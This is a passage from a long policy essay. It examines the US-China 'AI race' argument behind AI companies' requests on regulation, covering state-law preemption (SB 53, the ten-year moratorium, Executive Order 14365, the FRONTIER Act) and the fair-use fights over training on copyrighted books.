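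His account of the incentives is convincing, but incentives are weak evidence about whether a claim is true. OpenAI would benefit from the race story even if China were building AGI in secret. He also has to account for the statements by Xi and Gao Wen, which show that people in China use the language of great-power competition too. His position is strongest when limited to the AGI race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's published plans are consistent with that, though officials and researchers in Washington, as well as companies, helped build the story.

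Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. Companies could still make a weaker version of their argument without calling the contest a race. Chinese companies compete for customers, and China's military can use AI that falls well short of AGI, so a rule that seriously held back American developers would matter. But these concerns would not justify the claim that losing a few months could settle who dominates the world.

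### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, grants that AI raises real national security problems and asks whether deregulation would help solve them. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a government should put off or weaken safety rules until its country has won the race. He argues that this belief holds only if three assumptions are all true: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows companies down enough to matter, and that getting there first adds more to security than rushing takes away.

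Abiri argues against assuming that a lead will last. He points to the shrinking gap in test scores and gives several reasons to expect it to keep shrinking. The price of using a model as good as an earlier one fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Training a model at the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. Ideas also spread, because developers released about two thirds of the new general-purpose models of 2023 openly, researchers change jobs often, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. He also cites a remark in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it.

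This shows that followers can reach last year's frontier cheaply, which is different from overtaking the leader. The American lead of seven or eight months has lasted for several years, although the leading models have changed many times. Abiri is right that American companies' speed hasn't widened their lead. But a country that stays eight months ahead indefinitely has a short but durable lead, and a company could reasonably worry about losing it.

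He begins his discussion of the burden of regulation with China, which since July 2023 has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The rules require security assessments, filings with the government, and content that respects "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. This is a strong reply to supporters of deregulation, who often suggest that Chinese developers face no such burdens.

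The six-month delay is an awkward example for Abiri, though, because a delay that long would use up most of the American lead, which is what the companies fear from regulation. He also reports that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, and that the regulators had dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing. This suggests that how much a rule slows companies down depends heavily on its design and how well established it is.

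Abiri's evidence from other industries is mixed. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set up user fees and deadlines. These examples show that regulation can be made faster, but not that it takes no time. Even the shorter drug review would use up the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also cites, as early evidence about AI, a figure that 57% of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but that figure concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

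He therefore makes a good case that regulation need not slow developers much, but he doesn't show that it never will. So a company that opposes a rule still has to estimate how much that rule would slow development.

Abiri's last objection is that racing makes security worse, because it brings dangers closer and removes the means of dealing with them. In the near term he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, which rules on labelling, disclosure and liability could limit. In the medium term he fears that AI will help small groups make biological weapons, and he says nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In the long term he worries about AGI that its makers can't control, where a single mistake may be impossible to correct. If AI capabilities spread as fast as he thinks, adversaries will also soon have whatever American companies rush to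 build.

The speed at which AI spreads is also a problem for Abiri's own proposals. American safety rules do not bind Chinese developers, and a dangerous model released in Hangzhou is available in Ohio. Abiri proposes international agreement, with each country able to check what the others are doing, but he also describes how the rivalry has reduced past agreements to voluntary promises. Domestic rules can still prevent American models from causing harm and may make a later agreement easier.

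Abiri also overstates what the frontier AI companies asked for. OpenAI wanted voluntary testing in place of state rules, and Anthropic wanted more government testing than already existed. Neither proposed abandoning all oversight until the race was won. His argument is stronger against the general attitude that speed must come before safety than against any single filing.

### If AI speeds up its own development

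The best reply to both critics is that a lead of a few months could become much more valuable. Human researchers now limit how fast AI improves. If AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could accelerate as each system helps build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think this may already have begun, given how much AI companies rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

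Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster, and that an American company reaches this point eight months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese company gets there, the American company has made progress that would have taken more than six and a half years at the old speed. The Chinese company is still only eight months behind by the calendar, but its systems are far less advanced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024, writing that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months. Amadori and colleagues explain that some who share this view think the leader could then disable its rivals' weapons or stop their AI programmes.

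Anthropic's leaders have believed something like this for years. In a pitch to investors that the press reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Dario Amodei wrote in early 2025 that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself accepts that such a turning point is plausible. By the spring of 2026 the gap between the two countries showed no sign of one, though Anthropic's forecast was about the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models.

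This reply answers Abiri's point about durability better than his point about security. Past convergence is a poor guide if the process that produced it is about to change. But a company whose AI is improving ten times faster also has a tenth of the time to find out whether each new system is safe. Aschenbrenner answered that a healthy lead lets the leader slow down at the critical moment and use some of its advantage to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and that China might attack before it let the United States gain such an advantage. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Spies could also end the lead by stealing the model just when it became most valuable.

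Even if the reply is right, it supports some policies much more than others. Automated research needs a great deal of computing power, and a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights. These points support Anthropic's requests for chip controls and better security fairly directly. They support OpenAI's request for relief from state laws only if the company can show that those laws would delay automated research by a substantial part of eight months.

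## Preempting state AI laws

OpenAI put relief from state AI laws first among the requests in its filing. Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted something similar. Trump and several members of Congress have since tried to provide it, but none of their attempts had become a federal statute by early December 2026. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, which no state had when the companies wrote to OSTP.

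### OpenAI's offer of access for preemption

OpenAI's Lehane proposed that the Commerce Department run a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute. Companies that chose to take part would tell the government what they knew about their models' risks and abilities, and could test the models on secure federal premises. In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats, protect the information it received and make it easier for the companies to get federal contracts. It would also shield them from some legal liability, including by preempting state rules on "frontier model security".

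Preemption usually overrides a type of state law for everyone. Lehane wanted it only for participating companies, which makes his scheme resemble a national bank charter. An American bank can choose a national charter, which protects it from some state laws, but it must then accept federal examiners, who can fine or close it. Lehane named no comparable duty, no minimum for what a company had to share, and no penalty for holding something back. OpenAI had also agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute access to its new models, without any promise of preemption, so the government already had part of what OpenAI was now offering.

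Lehane also left unclear how much relief he wanted. He presented the trade as relief from the 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but the preemption clause covers only rules about frontier model security, with California's vetoed SB 1047 as the example. Many state AI bills concern other subjects, such as deepfakes or insurers' use of algorithms. Read narrowly, OpenAI's trade would have left most of the 781 bills alone, while a broad reading could have exempted a company from a deepfake law in exchange for giving the government its test results on biological weapons. Lehane wanted the federal office to "guarantee" that state laws would not undermine the American lead, but he acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the office could not guarantee this by itself.

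### What the other companies wanted

Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models", calling this "properly a federal prerogative", and offered nothing in exchange. It argued that a fragmented set of rules would slow AI development, and it wanted a national approach to privacy on similar grounds. It did not cite China in either request. Google's wording is broad enough to cover a state law on hiring software whenever the software runs on a frontier model.

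Andreessen Horowitz proposed regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted states to police harmful conduct within their borders, so a state could punish someone who used AI to commit fraud but could not tell the developer how to build or test the model. This approach works well for fraud but less well for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, because the most useful precautions are ones the developer must take, and the damage may be enormous by the time a state can prosecute anyone.

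Anthropic, which had not asked for preemption, said more about state laws a few months later, when Congress tried to suspend them.

### Whether state laws favour Chinese developers

Lehane argued that state AI laws benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. On paper, the laws treat both alike. A state can generally regulate anyone who does business there. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model, so a company in Hangzhou that offers such a model to Californians has the same duties as one in San Francisco.

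He was right about enforcement, though. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI in its home city, but DeepSeek is based in China, where a court is unlikely to enforce a Californian fine. A federal regulator would have the same trouble. But the federal government can keep a product out of the whole American market, which a state mostly can't. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release, which was about as far as they could easily go. Weak enforcement against Chinese companies is therefore a better reason for federal bans on their products than for relief from state laws.

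Lehane could have made a better argument from how these laws define a frontier model. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and Chinese developers have often used less. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 37 billion weights in use for each one. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one thirtieth of the threshold. A law like SB 53 would therefore not have covered R1, the model that alarmed Washington, even if it had been perfectly enforced.

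Small American developers are exempt for the same reason, and a Chinese company loses the exemption once it trains a large enough model. Still, as long as American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, such a threshold will tend to affect American companies first. How much that matters depends on what the law requires them to do.

### How many bills passed, and what they cost

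Most state AI bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA campaigns for preemption, so it has no reason to understate how many were enacted.

Very few of the enacted laws deal with frontier models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to one of the federal bills, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the leading ones. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents (usually within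 15 days), and not punish whistleblowers. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The developer does not need permission to train or release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety plans of this kind before California required them.

Estimates of the cost of compliance are rough. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several language models to estimate the labour that an early version of the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest figure is less than a year and a half of one person's work. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, but even ten times the highest figure would cost $5.6 million at $200 an hour, or about 1% of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

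Some laws do apply to smaller companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, and Trahan's office points out that it has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply too. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about start-ups with no lawyer on staff is a reasonable objection to AB 2013, but not to SB 53, which applies to almost no start-ups. AB 2013 is also the sort of law Lehane might have had in mind when he warned that state rules could weaken training data, though companies can still use the data they describe.

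CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published a much larger figure in November 2025, estimating that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if he is right about how quickly American businesses would adopt AI, he did not estimate how far state laws would set American developers back against Chinese ones, which Lehane's argument depends on.

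The frontier laws passed so far are therefore very unlikely to noticeably shorten American companies' lead of seven or eight months. A stricter law might shorten it. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If several states passed laws like that with conflicting definitions, a company could lose significant time sorting them out. The best argument for preemption is that it would guard against such laws, but that argument is about what states might do, and Lehane presented the advantage to China as something that already existed.

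### What China requires of its own developers

Lehane counted American regulation among China's advantages and did not mention that China regulates AI too. Chinese regulation can cause delays, as in Abiri's example of Baidu. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic images, audio and text followed in January 2023, a few months before the rules on generative AI services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

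The security assessment for a new chatbot follows a technical standard from early 2024, which lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Staff must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

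California requires AI developers to publish their safety plans, while China requires them to pass a test before releasing a product to the public. If the burden of regulation determined which country led in AI, Chinese companies would have more reason than American ones to seek relief from it.

The comparison has limits, however. China's rules for generative AI do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they need not slow research or sales abroad. They also mainly address political content and harm to consumers, so a developer could comply without doing much about the catastrophic risks in SB 53. China has one main national regulator for these services, so Chinese companies largely don't face the problem of fifty possible sets of rules that American companies complain about. OpenAI's comparison holds up on this narrower point.

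### The ten-year moratorium

Two months after the companies sent in their filings, the House of Representatives went further than OpenAI had asked. On 22 May 2025 it voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium covered far more than frontier model security, set up no federal office and required nothing from the companies in return.

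Several people in the industry cited competition with China in support of the moratorium. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn in June that the patchwork of state laws wasn't working and would have serious implications for the race with China. Chip Pickering, who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, told the *Financial Times* that the moratorium was important for that race. The moratorium would have suspended many state laws on subjects such as deepfakes of musicians, and neither man explained how such laws would help Chinese developers.

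Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He wrote that he sympathised with the worry about competing with China, and pointed to his own support for stronger export controls, but he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too fast and that Congress would be stopping the states from regulating it without adopting federal rules instead. He wanted Congress first to require developers to disclose how they test their models and limit the risks, and he accepted that such a law could then supersede state laws.

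The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates senators' hostility to preemption, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the opposition was broad. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican who proposed removing it, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Although the party wanted to beat China, the companies' warnings about China did not overcome such concerns.

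### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 53

California's legislature was considering SB 53 that summer. In August, Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency, or had joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first option was much the same trade he had offered the White House in March, except that California would now provide the relief. The second seems inconsistent with OpenAI's filing, in which he had criticised some state laws for being modelled on European regulation. But OpenAI had signed the European code by August, so it made sense to ask California to accept the same paperwork.

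Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It said it would prefer federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also said the bill would legally require practices that it and other developers already followed. A company gives up little by supporting a rule it already meets, and it gains if the rule stops competitors from doing less. Even so, Anthropic accepted a binding state law when most of the industry wanted fewer, and it was also asking Washington to be tougher on China.

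After Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules, because California can let developers report safety incidents under an equivalent federal system. This reaction does not fit well with the idea that state frontier laws give China a strategic advantage. It suggests that OpenAI worried less about the law's requirements than about having to follow several versions of them.

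### Trump's attempts to act without Congress

The White House had meanwhile looked for its own ways to discourage state laws. The Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The same passage said that the federal government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". The plan did not define "prudent", which left each funding agency to decide which laws qualified.

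In November, Trump made OpenAI's argument more briefly and bluntly. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts a post in which he declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. He gave no more evidence than Lehane had that state laws would have this effect.

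On 11 December 2025, after Congress had again failed to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. He also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the money left over in a federal broadband programme after paying for the networks. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

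As Butler says, an executive order can't cancel a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. The Supreme Court made constitutional challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI that a state law could conflict with.

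The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to find a conflict between state AI laws and existing federal law. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The reasoning, which Trump had set out in his order, is that a state might force developers to alter truthful outputs and so deceive consumers in breach of federal law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

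Colorado had changed its law by then. Its 2024 act required precautions against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had asked the legislature to revise the original act on the day he signed it, and legislators had already postponed its start date, though the lawsuits may have hurried them along. Elsewhere federal pressure had less effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

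On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework recommending a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said it showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Like the order, the framework did not preempt any state laws by itself, and Trump needed votes from both parties to get a national standard through the Senate.

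### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of such a law, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it took months of intense negotiation. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and sell AI, much as Andreessen Horowitz had suggested. Trahan's office said the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

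OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption, but Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have made cooperation compulsory. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay for outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Organisations licensed by CAISI would have judged whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risks, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the rules.

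They also weakened the argument from China, probably unintentionally. If duties like those in SB 53 handicap American developers against Chinese ones, the draft would have handicapped them more, since it added outside audits and daily fines. Both sponsors still appealed to American leadership. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying that the draft would ensure that the country "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan that it would let the United States set the global standard. They saw a single demanding set of rules as compatible with staying ahead. Lehane had also wanted a single federal system, but he objected to the burden of state rules as well as their number, and the draft would have reduced only the number.

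AI safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against it in Massachusetts. Trahan's office had said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt only others, such as AB 2013, but Roll Call found no such distinction in the text. Either way, state legislators could not have strengthened those three laws.

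The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws. AB 2013 would apparently survive, since the training data summary it requires falls outside all three areas.

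This covers much the same subjects as the narrow reading of OpenAI's request, but developers would face stricter terms in return. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, and fine a developer that disobeyed up to $10 million a day. The bill would also cover any developer of a frontier model "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", including Chinese developers that serve American customers. Collecting fines in China would still be a problem, but the sponsors did not intend to exempt Chinese companies.

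### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

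A federal floor would give the companies little of what they wanted in 2025. They would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter rules a state added, so the patchwork of state laws would remain, with a higher minimum. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one, which is hard when one requires audits and the other requires faster reports.

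Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Democrats towards a light-touch law. Democrats could also decide that no federal law is better than a weak one, because the state laws stay in force without one. The companies have more to lose from a stalemate than Democrats do, since state legislatures will meet again in January and can pass more laws while Congress argues.

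## Training on copyrighted work

A company that trains a language model copies an enormous amount of text. Most text from recent decades is under copyright, because the law protects a work as soon as its author writes it down. American AI companies rely on fair use to copy it without permission, and Lehane argued in OpenAI's filing that the race with China would be over if they lost that protection. In September 2026 the Trump administration sided with OpenAI in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit over this copying. The judge had not ruled by early December.

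American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. A use is more likely to be fair if it has a new purpose, which judges call "transformative", and less likely if it replaces the original in the market. Competition with other countries is not one of the factors, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges can also weigh the public benefits of copying, which gives a company some room to bring up national security.

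### What each company asked for

Lehane's requests were much milder than his warning. He wanted the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, check whether other countries were restricting American developers' access to data, and release more of its own data. He also asked it to monitor lawsuits at home and intervene "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". He was asking the government to defend his reading of American copyright law, not to change the law, while OpenAI was a defendant in several of the lawsuits.

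Lehane objected to foreign rules that let copyright owners opt out, writing that opt-outs make access to data less predictable, particularly for new companies with small budgets. EU law lets companies copy text to analyse it unless the copyright owner has reserved that right, and Britain was considering something similar. But under the EU's AI Act, any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe is expected to respect opt-outs, wherever it trained the model, so Chinese companies have the same duty there. A few months after Lehane wrote, OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, which commits signatories to honouring opt-outs.

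Platformer reported that Meta went further and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Such an order would have had limited effect, since a president can't amend the Copyright Act or tell judges how to apply it, though Trump could have told the Justice Department which side to take in court.

Google asked for much the same protection as OpenAI, but without the warning about China. It wrote that fair use and exceptions for text and data mining had been critical to AI, and that they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Anthropic did not discuss copyright in its filing, although a group of authors was already suing the company and it had as much to gain as OpenAI from a broad reading of fair use.

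### Whether Chinese developers have better access

Lehane wrote that there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to copyrighted data. Their access is restricted on paper. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect others' intellectual property when training models, and in February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay damages because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. But that case was about a model's output, and a Chinese court seems unlikely to stop one of the country's leading developers from training because an American publisher objects.

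In a 2024 paper on an earlier model, DeepSeek-VL, DeepSeek reported using 860,000 English e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. So Lehane was probably right about what Chinese developers do in practice.

American developers had also used pirate libraries. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from them, and Meta took books from sources including Anna's Archive. So in early 2025, Chinese developers had no clear advantage in access to English books. A ruling against fair use would give them one only if American developers had no other legal way to get the data.

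Developers can also buy licences or train their models in countries with different copyright laws. Japan and Singapore, for example, both allow companies to copy protected works for data analysis. An American company that trained its models there would be engaging in copyright arbitrage. The US government would dislike this because it wants the data centres at home, and publishers might still sue over what the models produced in the United States. But a company with this option could probably still compete with Chinese developers.

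### The 2025 rulings and Anthropic's settlement

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In a case brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

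If Alsup is right, an American company only needs to buy books to be allowed to train on them. At $20 each, seven million books would cost about $140 million, which a frontier AI company can easily afford.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He invited other plaintiffs to make a stronger case, because he thought AI could flood the market with competing books and that developers would therefore generally have to pay for the right to train on copyrighted books. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as finding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because of "poor lawyering".

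Chhabria also answered a version of Lehane's argument. Meta had told him that the public would suffer if companies could not train on copyrighted text without paying. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He wrote that the companies expected to make billions or even trillions of dollars from it, and that they would find a way to pay for the works if they needed them as badly as they said.

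The two judges agreed about the purpose of training but disagreed about its effect on the market. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other questions. The firm has represented OpenAI, though the rulings support its description.

Alsup's decision left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, and the case covered about 480,000 books, so the company could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. LexisNexis calls this the largest known copyright payout in American history. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month. The settlement covered past piracy and gave Anthropic no licence for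 future training, so the price mostly reflects the risk of a trial and is a poor guide to the value of a training licence.

### What licences would cost

Some companies already pay for data. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The same year, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence at $5,000 a book, with half going to the author. A company that raises billions of dollars can afford payments like those to News Corp.

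Licensing seven million books at $3,000 each would cost $21 billion, about a fifth of all American private investment in AI in 2024. A developer would not pay that much for every obscure book, and owners would accept less for most of them, but the total could still be large enough to slow even a frontier company, and it would shut out most start-ups.

No company could negotiate with all the owners of the web text it trains on, whatever the price, because the text comes from billions of pages, including anonymous forum posts. This is the best argument for OpenAI's position. Lehane hardly mentioned it, though he did write that unpredictable access hurts smaller companies. Congress could deal with the problem in other ways. It could set up blanket licences for text, like those that radio stations buy from royalty-collecting organisations instead of negotiating with every songwriter, or it could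 limit the damages that courts can award for training.

### How much the data matters

Lehane's argument depended on data making a large difference to a model's quality. But in the same filing he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and he named data as one of those resources. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling adds the same amount, so a developer that lost half its data would lose only the gain from the last doubling.

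Researchers at DeepMind put numbers on this in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion weights in use and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.88. With half the data, it gives 1.90, and the developer could make up the difference by building a model about 75% larger. American companies, with roughly ten times China's computing capacity, could train a model that size.

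But if the developer loses nine tenths of its data, it needs a model about fifty times larger to compensate. That would be impractical, because the developer would have to run the larger model for every user as well as train it.

These figures are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the models it came from and treat all text as equally useful, when a good textbook is probably more useful than the same number of words from a comment section. Newer methods such as R1's also rely more on text that models generate. Still, the calculation suggests that the effect of a ruling depends on how much data it would remove. An opt-out rule, or a duty to buy books instead of pirating them, would leave developers with most of their data. Only a ruling that made nearly all web text unusable, with no workable licensing system, could do the kind of damage Lehane described.

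### What creators and publishers replied

More than 400 people from Hollywood, including Ben Stiller, Mark Ruffalo and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission opposing any weakening of copyright. According to Platformer, they wrote that AI companies could get their work by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders", as every other industry does. They also argued from national strength, writing that American film and television support 2.3 million jobs and give the country influence abroad.

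Two newspaper groups published editorials that week urging Trump to reject the companies' position. Both owned papers that were already suing OpenAI, so they had as direct an interest in the outcome as OpenAI did.

In July 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books. Its chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, called the practice the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci told senators that he felt robbed of everything he had created. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, described how developers had downloaded books from pirate sites. Competition with China is a weak defence of this conduct, because the companies could have bought most of the books for a tiny fraction of what they spent on computing.

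Lehane had complained that the Chinese Communist Party sees violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw". He can say this and still defend training on copyrighted work, since fair use is by definition not a violation. But he also used China's disregard for copyright as a reason to let American companies do the same kind of copying, and creators could fairly ask why the United States should adopt a practice he condemned in China.

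*The New York Times* has since obtained better evidence of market harm than the authors who sued Meta had. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written internally that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". This is hard to reconcile with Lehane's statement to the government that OpenAI's training does not erode the commercial value of existing works. But Turley was writing about finished products, and OpenAI can reply that a court should judge those separately from training.

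### The case for fair use without China

Lee (2025), a law professor who tracks the lawsuits, testified at the same Senate hearing. He supports fair use for training, and in later work he argues that an AI-generated book does not cause the kind of harm copyright law recognises merely by belonging to the same genre as an author's book, because nobody owns a genre such as detective fiction. Sag, another law professor, has long argued that copying is fair when nobody gets to read the copied expression, as when a computer analyses a book for patterns.

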